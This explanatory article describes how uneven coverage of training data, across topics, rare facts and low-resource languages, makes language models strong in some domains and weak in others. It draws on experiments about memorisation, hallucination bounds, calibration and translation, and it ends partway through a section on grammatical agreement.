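# How uneven training data make AI models strong in some domains and weak in others

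## Training data, domains and uneven competence

A large language model learns from text, and later from practice tasks, and neither covers all subjects evenly. A typical model's training data contain a lot of English, Python and consumer advice, but very little Occitan or irrigation law. The model's reliability varies across subjects in much the same way. A *domain* is a body of subject matter or tasks in which someone can measure how often a model is right, such as tax law, the Yoruba language or programming in Brainfuck (a deliberately awkward language with eight commands). *Data coverage* is the amount and variety of material relevant to a domain in a model's training. When a capable model fails at something that looks easy, thin coverage is often part of the explanation but seldom all of it.

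### A network that solves only the hard puzzles

Hardly anyone can trace a particular failure of a commercial model to a particular gap in its training data. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, Aatish Bhatia (2026) built a model small enough to make this possible. The 15 puzzle is a four-by-four tray with fifteen numbered tiles and one empty space, and the player slides tiles until the numbers are in order. Bhatia turned the puzzle into a language of 17 symbols, with one for each tile, one for the empty space, and a full stop meaning "solved". Each sentence gives the starting board in sixteen symbols, then lists the tiles in the order they slide, and ends with the full stop.

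A conventional solving program solved a million randomly scrambled puzzle boards. A small GPT (the type of network behind ChatGPT) was trained only on those solutions, learning to predict the next symbol, which here means the next move. On 3,000 new boards, it reproduced the solving program's exact moves 2,996 times. It solved two of the remaining four by another route and failed the other two. Memorization cannot explain this result, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible arrangements.

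Then Bhatia gave the network a board one move from solved. It made a few moves and then tried to slide a tile that could not move. It did the same with a board already solved, where the right response was just the full stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

This happens because shuffling rarely produces an easy board. Most random boards need at least 30 moves, and only about one in three million lies within 20 moves of the solution. A million random boards contain, on average, a third of one such board, so the network had probably never started from an easy position. Yet every one of the million solutions passes through a board one move from solved just before it ends. Such boards were in the data a million times, but always at the end of a long run of moves and practically never as the sixteen symbols that open a sequence. A definition of coverage therefore has to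 include variety as well as amount.

A full-sized model has far more material to draw on than Bhatia's network did, and can often use related material when a question takes an unfamiliar form. The network still clearly shows that a gap in the data can, by itself, make a model play almost perfectly in some situations and helplessly in similar ones, while remaining just as confident.

AI researchers call a model's performance *jagged* when it does well on some tasks but fails at others that look similar or easier to a person. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) traces the word to Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, whose 2023 field experiment with consultants found that the line between what AI could and could not do did not match what people found difficult. Hans Moravec had already noted in 1988 that high-level reasoning took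 machines less computation than basic perception.

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind also propose a measure of jaggedness. They express each of a model's scores as a distance from the human average, in human standard deviations, and take the spread of those distances. In their worked example, which has only two tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above human experts on a mathematics contest and 1.02 below the human average on a set of visual puzzles, which gives a jaggedness of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, came out at 0.91, mostly because it had caught up on the puzzles. By this definition, a model that is equally bad at everything has no jaggedness, and the comparison is always with humans. Bhatia's network is not jagged when measured against its own training data, because it is good at what it was trained on.

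Large models are also uneven. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) described leading systems that answered expert-level science questions but still had trouble counting the objects in a picture or recovering from a basic error in a long task.

### What goes into a full-sized model

In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, the model processes a huge body of text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token. An optimising program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next slightly more likely. This procedure doesn't check whether the text is true. A fact repeated on ten thousand pages gets ten thousand such adjustments, far more than a fact mentioned on three.

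In *post-training*, which comes next, fine-tuning applies much the same procedure to a smaller, chosen set of conversations and worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, these are scored, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score can come from human preferences, or it can be a *verifiable reward*, which a program computes by checking the answer to a sum or running a piece of code.

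Few laboratories publish what they feed into these stages. The Allen Institute for AI does, and Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, give the full pretraining mix of the institute's Olmo 3 models:

| Source | Tokens available | Tokens in the mix | Share of the mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 13.6% |
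| Code from GitHub | 137 billion | 409 billion | 6.9% |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 2.6% |
| Papers in LaTeX | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 0.9% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.04% |

As the second and third columns show, the builders used a little over half of the web text they had, repeated the code about three times, and repeated the mathematical pages more than four times. They also kept only English text. Multilingual corpora are also skewed. *MrBERT* (2026), which documents a family of multilingual text encoders, lists about 21,500 tokens of English for every token of Occitan.

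The Allen Institute chose the proportions of Olmo's training data by experiment. The team trained many tiny models, each on a different mix, measured them on a suite of benchmarks, and fitted a formula that predicts scores from proportions. Then they searched for the mix with the best predicted average. When they used a suite that leaned towards question answering, mathematics or code, the search returned a mix that favoured the same area, so a laboratory's choice of benchmarks ends up determining what data its models are trained on.

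The label "web pages", at 76%, gives little idea of what the text contains. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) divides web text by topic and format. A large model labelled a sample of pages, and a small classifier trained on those labels then sorted 200 billion tokens of cleaned web text. Entertainment made up 8.1%, politics 7.9%, business and finance 7.5%, sport and fitness 7.3%, science and technology 4.1%, and crime and law 3.1%. A single topic covering manufacturing, mining, agriculture and utilities made up 1.7%. By format, personal blogs had the largest share at 22.9%, followed by product pages at 11.5%, while academic writing made up 2.7% and technical documentation 0.6%. These figures are estimates, since the classifier matched only 93.5% of the topic labels that the large model assigned with confidence. The topics are also coarse, so "crime and law" includes both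 celebrity trials and case law on easements.

Dividing the data more finely reveals a *long tail*, the very many facts or topics that each appear only a few times. Websites in the same corpus have a similar distribution. About 18,500 sites contributed more than a thousand documents each, and 14.7 million contributed fewer.

Wettig and colleagues tested whether these proportions affect what a model can do by training models of the same size on the same number of tokens and changing only the mix. One mix, tuned for a multiple-choice exam of academic subjects, raised the share of science and technology from 4.1% to 26.3%. The model trained on it scored 70.2% on easy school-science questions, against 62.2% for the model trained on the natural mix. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, it scored 52.7%, against 57.5%. The models were small, with about 1.4 billion parameters, and the score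 on the academic exam itself changed by only two points. Still, most evidence on coverage is correlational, whereas this experiment shows that a single change to the data caused a gain in one domain and a loss in another.

Training data can also become skewed without anyone intending it. A popular filter called FineWeb-Edu keeps pages that a model rates as educational. Wettig and colleagues found that it nearly quadrupled the share of science and technology and cut the shares of entertainment and sport to about a fifth of their previous levels. When they copied only the filter's proportions of topics and formats, and ignored its page-by-page ratings, they kept up to 84% of its benefit, so much of what is called quality filtering is selection by topic and format.

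### How later training sharpens the skew

Many developers now add a midtraining stage between pretraining and post-training, using less text but choosing it more selectively. For Olmo 3, this stage used 100 billion tokens, about 19% of them synthetic mathematics and 20% code. Other recent models give code a larger share. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports a midtraining mix of 45% coding skills, 30% science and mathematics and 15% general knowledge, and *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a pretraining schedule in which code rises from 23% in the first phase to 42% in the second.

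The effect on Olmo 3 was large but uneven. During midtraining, the 32-billion-parameter model's average mathematics score rose from 48.4 to 69.7, its code score from 29.8 to 39.7, and its question-answering score from 76.1 to 79.4. Ettinger and colleagues compared the finished base models with their predecessors and attribute both clear gains in science and mathematics and a slight loss of general knowledge to the emphasis on those two subjects.

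Reinforcement learning widened the gap between mathematics and factual scores again. Before that stage, the Olmo model that reasons step by step scored 70.7 on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics contest for school students, and 37.0 on PopQA, a test of short factual questions. After the longest run, it scored 78.1 and 30.9. PopQA scores barely vary between repeated runs, so the drop is real, but it is unclear from the scores alone whether the model lost the facts or only changed how it answers.

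Even within mathematics, the gains were uneven. Noukhovitch (2026), in *Learning to Solve Hard Problems in RL for LLMs*, sorted the thirty AIME questions by how often a smaller Olmo model solved them before reinforcement learning. The model improved dramatically on questions it had already solved occasionally, but its success rate was still zero at the end of training on most of those it had failed in all 32 attempts. A problem that a model never solves produces no rewarded attempt to learn from, so reinforcement learning tends to improve a model where it already has some ability. Morris and colleagues suspect something similar on a larger scale. They suggest, as a guess for developers to test, that broader pretraining data may make a model's abilities more even, while reinforcement learning on checkable goals may make them less even.

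### Knowing, and acting on it

A *hallucination* is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Hallucinations would do less harm if doubtful answers came with a warning. *Calibration*, the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right, measures whether they do.

Suppose a model answers 200 questions and attaches 80% confidence to every answer. It gets 95 of 100 right in a domain that its training data cover well, and 65 of 100 right in a domain they barely cover. Its overall accuracy is exactly 80%, so a tester who looks only at the total will report perfect calibration, even though the model overstates its reliability by 15 percentage points in the second domain.

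*Abstention* means declining to answer, or saying that one does not know. When a model should abstain depends on the penalty for a mistake. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses *c* points, and an abstention earns nothing. An answer with probability *p* of being right then scores *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) on average, which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). If a mistake loses three points, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. The model in the example reports 80% confidence in every answer, so it answers every question. In the thin domain it earns 65 points and loses 105. If it had abstained there, its *answer rate* (the share of questions it answers) would have halved, and its total score would have doubled from 40 to 80.

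It helps to ask separately whether a model is weak in a domain, whether its confidence falls where its accuracy falls, and whether it responds to low confidence by abstaining, looking something up or passing the task to a person. A model can pass any one of these tests and fail the next. Bhatia's network was weak on easy boards, and its probabilities did not reflect this. It also could not have abstained, because none of its 17 symbols meant "I don't know".

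In *Jagged Intelligence*, in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell writes that today's systems lack a sense of when to be confident and when to be uncertain. This general claim is hard to assess because a system's confidence may match its accuracy well in chemistry and badly in local history, so each domain has to be tested separately.

### Other causes, and missing records

A model's poor performance in a domain does not always come from a gap in its training data. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had settled a longstanding open problem in graph theory, yet it scored poorly on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of two-dimensional puzzle games. OpenAI reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) that the score tripled after it let the model keep its earlier reasoning from step to step and switched on compaction, which condenses the older part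 of a long session. With these changes, the model solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first. The training data were the same before and after, so they were not the main cause of the low score.

The wording of a problem also affects performance. Mitchell describes work at Apple in which researchers added an irrelevant remark to simple arithmetic problems, such as that five of the kiwis were smaller than average, and every model they tested in 2025 did substantially worse. If this counts as a coverage gap because textbook problems rarely contain irrelevant remarks, almost any failure would count as one. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, attributes much of the unevenness to which tasks laboratories can check automatically and choose to train on.

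Separating these causes would require a record of what each model was trained on, but such records are scarce and some are incomplete. *Motif 3* (2026) names the public datasets that supply about 70% of its model's 12.5 trillion pretraining tokens, but states that the list is not exhaustive. Better tools exist for open data, such as *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a 24-trillion-token web corpus in which every document is labeled by topic, format and quality. For most models, though, researchers estimate coverage from a proxy. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) estimates how often certain phrases occurred in the training text of OLMo 2, an earlier model from the Allen Institute, by counting them in Dolma, an open corpus that is similar but not identical to the actual training mix. The paper marks those rates as approximate. The proxies for closed models are cruder, such as the number of web pages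 that mention a person or the number of Wikipedia articles in a language.

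## Facts that appear in few documents

When a model's training data are public, researchers can count how often a fact appears in them instead of estimating it from a proxy. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) did this for two large sets of factual questions. Models were more likely to answer a question correctly when their training data contained more documents relevant to it.

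### Counting the documents behind a question

Counting the documents that contain a fact is difficult because the same fact can be worded in many ways. Kandpal and colleagues used *entity linking*, in which a program identifies the people, places and things named in a text and matches each to an entry in a reference database. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", the program counted as relevant any document that mentioned both Dante and Florence, whatever the wording. Processing 2.1 terabytes of training text this way took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.

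The count is rough, since many documents mention Dante and Florence without saying where he was born. When the team read one relevant document for each of 300 questions, 33% of the documents contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something useful. Counting documents that mention the question's subject alone (Dante) or the answer alone (Florence) worked less well. Among questions with fewer than five relevant documents, those counts no longer predicted whether a model would be right.

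BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of trivia questions with around ten relevant documents in its training data, and more than 55% of those with around ten thousand. Accuracy also depended on model size. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, BLOOM-176B was over four times as accurate as the smallest BLOOM model, which has 560 million parameters.

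Kandpal and colleagues tested whether questions about obscure things are harder by giving human annotators the relevant Wikipedia text. The annotators did best on questions about facts that appear in the fewest documents. Rare facts tend to be simple and to come from short articles.

Most of the trivia questions concern facts with between 100 and 100,000 relevant documents, so an overall score on such a test is a poor measure of performance on the long tail. Yet most entities are in the tail. *LMEnt* (2025) documents a pretraining corpus of 3.6 billion tokens in which about 4.3 million entities have at least one hyperlink. Roughly a million have exactly one, another 2.2 million have between two and ten, and only 13,000 have more than a thousand.

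### Removing the documents

This correlation could have a hidden cause, so Kandpal and colleagues ran an experiment. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a 305-gigabyte collection of English web pages. Then they picked 100 trivia questions from each band of document counts (one to ten, ten to a hundred, and so on), deleted every document relevant to these questions, and trained a second model on the rest.

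The second model did much worse than the first on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. On questions that had only a few, the two models scored about the same, because the first had also done badly. The team had deleted about 30% of C4, which shortened the second model's training and made it slightly worse in general, so they compared the models only on questions whose documents they had deleted. The experiment is good evidence that relevant documents make a model more accurate on well-covered facts, but it provides little evidence about the rarest facts, because the first model already got most of those questions wrong.

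Collecting more web text would probably not fix the problem, because facts that are rare in one scrape of the web are usually rare in others. Kandpal and colleagues ranked the trivia questions by document count in five separately collected corpora, and the rankings were nearly the same, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97.

### Looking the answer up

Retrieval worked much better. Kandpal and colleagues gave a family of open models called GPT-Neo the 300 words of Wikipedia surrounding each answer. Accuracy rose dramatically, most of all on rare facts. The usual pattern reversed, and the models did slightly better on questions with few relevant documents than on questions with many, as the human annotators had.

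In practice, a system has to find the right passage itself. The team therefore tried BM25, a standard search formula that matches words, and gave the models its top three paragraphs. This improved accuracy regardless of how many documents mentioned a fact, again with the largest gains on rare facts. The search was a little less likely to find the right paragraph for a rare fact, so accuracy still depended somewhat on how many documents covered it. That dependence was much weaker than before, because a search needs only one good page, whereas a model may need hundreds of repetitions to memorise the same fact.

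### What happened to the forecast

Kandpal and colleagues also estimated how large a model would have to be to match human accuracy without retrieval. For questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, they plotted the accuracy of the BLOOM models against the logarithm of their size, and the points lay almost exactly on a straight line. Extending the line to human-level accuracy gave more than 10^18 parameters, although the paper's introduction says 10^15. Even the smaller figure is hundreds of times larger than any model whose size is public.

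The straight-line relationship has held up well. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 93 open models, with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, on factual questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to accuracy. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, even though small models have improved very quickly on reasoning tests. Models can learn a reasoning procedure more efficiently, but they have to memorize a fact such as the year a student programming contest began, because they can't work it out.

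The forecast that models would need to be impossibly large looks less sound. GPT-5.5 answered 82.6% of Li's questions, and Li estimates from this score that it has the factual capacity of an open model with 1.5 to 15 trillion parameters. In the most obscure tier, the best models still scored only 22–28%, partly through lucky guesses. Li's questions differ from Kandpal's, so the scores are not directly comparable, but Li's results suggest a reason to distrust the long extrapolation. Accuracy within a tier tends to follow an S-shaped curve as models grow. Among the open models, a tenfold increase in size added about two percentage points in the most obscure tier and about thirty in the fourth. A straight line fitted to the flat beginning of such a curve would greatly overestimate the size needed. Some of this steepness comes from Li's method, which sorted the questions partly by which of six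 reference models could answer them.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) raised a more basic challenge in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* by testing whether models actually lack the facts they fail to recall. For each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, they gave each model the original passage, cut off just before the answer, and counted the fact as stored if the model could usually supply the answer. They then asked about the same facts in ordinary questions, without the passage.

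GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without step-by-step reasoning they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-read pages and 94.5% of those from the least-read pages. The gap was wider in recall, where it could produce 84.6% of the stored popular facts when asked but only 63.3% of the stored rare ones. Letting the model reason first raised recall by 20 points for rare facts and 11 points for popular ones.

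So thin coverage can make a fact hard to reach even when the model has stored it. Smaller models still often fail to store facts at all. Gemma 3 had failed to store 85% of the facts with one billion parameters and 23% with 27 billion. Testing on facts from Wikipedia also favours the models, since anything with an article is fairly prominent. Li's hardest questions include some about computer scientists with 10 to 50 citations. Reasoning did not help in that tier, as one would expect if the models had never stored the facts.

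### How much a model can store

Researchers invent facts so that they can measure exactly how much a model stores. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of imaginary people, choosing each person's birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer at random. Because the choices are random, they could calculate that each biography contains about 47.6 bits of information, excluding the name. The accuracy of a trained model then shows how many bits it must have stored.

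Models of many sizes and designs could store about two bits per parameter after training on each fact 1,000 times in varied wordings, and about one bit per parameter after 100 exposures. At two bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, enough for nearly 300 million of these biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that this exceeds all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks.

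Even a fairly small model has room for all that information, but it can miss much of it when most of its training text is junk. Allen-Zhu and Li first trained models only on biographies. When they made seven-eighths of the training text junk, capacity for the useful facts fell twentyfold, even though each one still appeared 100 times. The loss was threefold with 300 exposures and 1.3-fold with 1,000. Putting a special marker at the start of every useful document cut the twentyfold loss to twofold. A web address at the top of a page might have a similar effect, since the model can learn which sites are dense with facts.

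*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) surveys other ways rare facts get lost. Training on common material can overwrite what a model learned from a rare document, and the sampling rules that choose each word of an answer often discard improbable words, which may include the right one.

### Why knowledge comes in patches

As a source's share of the training data grows, the amount a model learns from it can jump suddenly instead of rising gradually. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed synthetic biographies with ordinary web text in varying proportions. A model with 410 million parameters learned almost none of the biographies when they made up 30% of the training text, but its accuracy was 80% when they made up 40%.

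Model size had a similar threshold. With the data mix held constant, small models memorized almost nothing, but above a certain size, accuracy jumped to over 60%.

Longer training did not help much below the threshold. Gu and colleagues trained a 70-million-parameter model on a mix with 20% biographies until each biography had appeared about 3,000 times, but its accuracy was still near zero. Allen-Zhu and Li had found that 1,000 exposures were plenty, even with junk in the mix, so accuracy must depend on what else the model could be learning as well as on the number of exposures.

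Gu and colleagues explain the jump by comparing the model to someone packing a knapsack, because it has limited capacity and training fills that capacity with whatever most reduces the average prediction error over all the text. Suppose a fraction *r* of the text comes from the biographies, and each fact appears with frequency *p* within them. Using one more bit of capacity on the biographies reduces the average error by *r* × *p*. Using it on web text also reduces the error, but each additional bit helps less than the last, because the model learns the most useful patterns first. In a small model, another bit always reduces the error more when used on web text, so all the capacity goes there. In a large enough model, the reduction from another bit of web text falls below *r* × *p*, and the model starts to learn the biographies. All the biographies in the experiment are equally common, so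 this happens for all of them at the same model size.

According to the theory, if error on web text falls with capacity *M* in proportion to 1/*M*^α, the lowest frequency at which a fact is worth learning falls in proportion to 1/*M*^(α+1). Gu and colleagues measured α at 0.283 on their web corpus, so the predicted exponent is 1.283. When they trained models on biographies of varying frequency, they measured an exponent of 1.152. At that rate, a model ten times larger can learn facts about fourteen times rarer. Three families of real models (Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2) showed a similar pattern on PopQA, where the team used Wikipedia page views in place of frequency, though the slope differed between families.

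This helps to explain why a model's knowledge is patchy. If two local histories are written in the same style, but one is mentioned slightly more often on the web and the threshold falls between them, the model may know the more mentioned one well and the other hardly at all. A user could not tell from the subjects themselves which was which. The curve from Kandpal and colleagues looks smooth because it averages thousands of facts with different thresholds and imprecise document counts. Gu and colleagues likewise expect the jumps to blur in a varied source such as Wikipedia, but still to apply to individual facts.

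Thresholds also make small-scale tests of training data, like those used to choose the Olmo 3 mix, less reliable. A tiny model may learn nothing from a source that would help a large one, and Gu and colleagues warn that the tiny model's score is then almost useless for predicting the large model's gain.

Gu and colleagues suggest two remedies. The first is to remove some of the data. When they kept 56.25% of the biographies and left the biographies' overall share of the training text unchanged, each remaining biography appeared more often, and accuracy rose from almost zero to about 40%. When they kept 62.5%, accuracy was still almost zero. The second remedy is to restate facts briefly. They added lines giving a name, birth date and occupation to a set of real Wikipedia biographies. Once the added lines amounted to 30% of the length of the original biographies, the model learned twenty times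 as many facts.

### Facts seen only once

Even a model with unlimited capacity could not learn the facts that are missing from its training data. Kalai and Vempala (2023) showed in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that the number of facts appearing exactly once in the data is a rough estimate of how many errors to expect from these missing facts.

Suppose the training data contain 100 million statements of people's birthdays, all true, and 20 million of them are about people who appear only once. A statement removed at random would then have a 20% chance of being about someone who appears nowhere in the rest of the collection. This suggests that about 20% of further statements from the same source would be about people missing from the data. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate.

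A *base model*, one that has been through pretraining but not post-training, should be roughly calibrated, because pretraining adjusts it to match the source's probabilities. Statements to which it gives a certain probability should turn up about that often in real text. About 20% of the birthday statements a calibrated model generates will therefore be about people who don't appear in its training data. With no information about their birthdays, and if every date is equally likely, 364 out of 365 of these statements will be false, so the model's error rate on birthdays will be close to 20%.

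Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the argument to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". They prove that, with at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*W* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

Here *s* is the number of questions that appear exactly once with an answer, divided by *N*, the number of training examples. *W* is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, and *δ* measures how far the model is from being calibrated. In the birthday example, *s* is 0.2, *W* is 364 and *N* is 100 million, so the error rate must be at least 0.2 − 0.005 − 0.015, or 18%, minus *δ*. Kalai and colleagues prove that a perfectly calibrated model can keep its error rate down to about 20.1% in this case, so the bound is fairly tight. The bound is much looser for small datasets, dropping to just under 8% with a million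 examples and the same *s*.

The number of people who appear once in the training data indicates how many others are absent from it. The model's errors are not necessarily about the people who appear once.

Kalai and Vempala show that the bound applies separately to each type of fact. They imagine a collection of posts about what people ate for lunch, half of which state a fact found nowhere else. A calibrated model would invent about half of its statements about lunch. The same model might make almost no errors about capital cities, because those facts appear on so many web pages.

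The proofs greatly simplify the world by assuming that the training data contain no falsehoods and that each document states at most one fact. The 2025 version also assumes that test questions come from the same distribution as the training questions and that each answer can be written in only one way. Kalai and colleagues expect real models to make more errors than the bound requires, because real data are messier.

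The crucial assumption is that the facts are arbitrary, so that knowing some of them doesn't help with the others. Arithmetic is different, because a model that has never seen 17 compared with 252,395 can learn from other examples how to tell which number is larger. A rare sum therefore need not produce an error the way a rare birthday does. Models do make mistakes on rule-governed tasks, such as counting the letters in a word, but those mistakes must have another cause.

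Scientific facts are easier to predict than birthdays but harder than arithmetic, because existing results make some untested chemical formulas more plausible than others without settling which of them work. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) adapts the bound to such cases. If half of the plausible candidates are true, a model that proposes them will make about one discovery for every falsehood. The team also trained models on materials science and genomics data with different proportions of facts seen once. Models trained on a higher proportion of these facts made more correct predictions about results published after their training data ended. So while many facts seen once indicate a high risk of error about birthdays, they can also indicate room for discovery in chemistry.

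The bound also gives no reason to expect errors on facts that a model has seen several times. Kalai and Vempala thought that references to academic papers would usually be among these facts, since even an uncited paper appears on its authors' CVs and in several indexes. Models nonetheless invent references, and *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) suggests that many papers are rarer in training data than Kalai and Vempala supposed. It searched two open training corpora for 6,048 papers by title and first author. Papers with four citations or fewer hardly appeared, while those with more than 128 appeared far more often. The search counted only titles directly followed by a name, so it would have missed papers listed in another format. Kalai and Vempala also allow that a model might lack the capacity to remember every reference, in which case it could still benefit from looking references up, even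 in a database built entirely from its own training data.

Finally, the bound constrains only models that are calibrated in this statistical sense. A model that always said "I don't know", or one that only repeated statements from its training data, would make no errors. But it would be badly calibrated, so *δ* would be large and the bound would not rule out an error rate of zero. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, reduced a model's hallucinations by deliberately miscalibrating it, pushing its probabilities towards facts it had learned well. Post-training can also teach a model to abstain when a fact is too rare, although Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks discourage this by giving no credit for "I don't know".

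## Languages with little written text

The same fact can be common in English and rare in almost every other language. According to *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), English makes up 41% of the pages in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many pretraining corpora draw on. German makes up 6%, Kinyarwanda 0.003% and Fijian 0.0001%. Kinyarwanda has 13 million speakers, but both it and Fijian are *low-resource* languages, meaning that they have little text to train on. A model trained on such data may fail to state in Kinyarwanda a fact that it can state in English, and it may also be bad at Kinyarwanda itself.

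### Facts that stay in one language

A model can store a fact once, in an internal form that doesn't depend on language, and recall it when asked in any language, but this doesn't happen reliably. *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (2026) uses the term *compartmentalization* for the alternative, in which a model stores the same thing separately for each form in which it appeared. The model then uses extra capacity to store a fact it learned in two languages, and it may be unable to recall a fact in one language if it learned it only in another. The paper cites tests in which leading models, answering without step-by-step reasoning, consistently failed to recall facts that appeared in only one language's Wikipedia when asked in other languages.

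*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) tested whether a model could recall facts in Persian that it had learned in English. Researchers removed every Persian mention of certain entities from the model's continued training data, so it had to learn about them in English. When they asked about those entities in Persian, the transfer score was only 39.9%, so most of the facts had not carried over.

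According to *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025), a controlled study, models start to separate languages very early in training. How far they separate them depends on how well the language of a text predicts which facts it contains, and on how easily the model can detect the language, which is trivial when the scripts differ.

A tokeniser's vocabulary also favours strings that are common in its training text, so most English words are a single token while words in other languages often break into several. Rasymas and Kvedaras (2026) examined four models in *English Calibration Erodes Lithuanian in Expert-Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* and found that an English word took about 1.3 tokens and a Lithuanian word between 2.6 and 3.2. A fixed number of tokens therefore covers about half as much Lithuanian text as English, and splitting words into fragments gives a model fewer shared pieces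 for connecting the two languages. Users also pay more for text that takes more tokens, because providers charge by the token. Burkert and colleagues found that Google's tokeniser used 2.2 times as many tokens per character for Khmer as for English, and that some other companies' tokenisers used more than ten times as many.

If a model has stored a fact but can't easily recall it in one language, asking in another should help. *When Language Shapes Thought* (2025) found that models work mainly in the language of the question, which limits their access to knowledge stored in other languages. In *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026), trying several languages before answering improved recall in every model tested. Some facts are easier to recall in the language of the place they concern than in English.

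### Translating out and back

Developers often report a model's multilingual ability as its score on a mathematics or knowledge test translated into other languages. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) showed in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* that such tests mostly measure mathematics or knowledge. Across six model variants, scores on a translated mathematics contest had a correlation of 0.94 with scores on an English one. The team also examined one Qwen model's mistakes in French, Russian and Thai and found that all of them were reasoning errors rather than misunderstandings of the question.

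In round-trip translation, a model translates an English text into another language and then, in a separate request, back into English. A judge compares the two English texts, so the test doesn't require an expert in the other language, such as Dzongkha. M-GATE does this with 100 short English sentences and 29 languages. Three small models from different companies rate how much of the meaning survived. On a sample of 300 results, their average rating correlated at 0.78 with that of three professional linguists. In a typical loss, "she dismissed his concerns" comes back as "the concerns were dismissed", which leaves out who dismissed them.

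On the 50 hardest sentences, 53 models averaged 0.89 in Portuguese and 0.88 in German on a scale from 0 to 1, but only 0.31 in Guarani, 0.30 in Quechua and 0.29 in Fijian. Scores correlated at 0.86 with the logarithm of a language's share of Common Crawl. The correlation was about as strong among Indo-European languages alone as among the others, so language family does not explain it.

Maltese is an exception. It scored 0.74, although its web share is about the same as Kinyarwanda's. Maltese is an official language of the European Union, and Burkert and colleagues suggest that professionally translated documents and institutional investment make up for the lack of web pages. The method is imperfect because errors in the two directions can cancel out, and a low score may partly reflect how different a language is from English.

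In a harder test, Skorobogat and colleagues had models translate 200 texts through chains of four languages and back into English. A judge model deducted one point for a minor error, five for a major one and 25 for a critical one, and texts passed if they scored at least 80. The table shows the percentage of texts that passed for four of the strongest models.

| Model | High-resource chains | Medium-resource chains | African chain | South American chain |
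|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.0 | 94.7 | 78.5 | 40.0 |
| GLM-5, with reasoning | 89.8 | 80.0 | 30.5 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3.5 397B, with reasoning | 89.5 | 82.0 | 41.0 | 15.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B, without reasoning | 89.0 | 81.3 | 60.0 | 4.0 |

The two low-resource chains are an African one, which goes through Swahili, Arabic, Hausa and Amharic, and a South American one, which goes through Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish and Guarani. The models' scores are within eight points of each other on the high-resource chains, but their averages over the two low-resource chains range from 19% to 59%. A buyer who compared the models only in German or Japanese would miss the biggest difference between them.

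Chaining translations also magnifies differences in quality. If each of five translations independently has a 98% chance of preserving a text well enough, about 90% of texts will survive the whole chain. At 80% per translation, only about 33% will. The pass rates therefore exaggerate how much worse a single translation is. The main evidence that pass rates reflect what users care about is a correlation of 0.94 with user ratings, but this covers six model variants and seven widely used languages, none of them low-resource.

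### Grammar before and after post-training

Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, tested grammatical agreement in 101 languages. Each item pairs a correct sentence with one containing an agreement error, such as "many details remains". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. These are the average percentages for the largest model in each of six families:

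| Text in Common Crawl | Languages | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 100 billion tokens | 7 | 97.9 | 94.5 |
| 1 billion to 100 billion | 38 | 93.9 | 89.9 |
| 10 million to 1 billion | 20 | 83.2 | 79.0 |
| 10 million or fewer | 36 | 65.3 | 62.5 |

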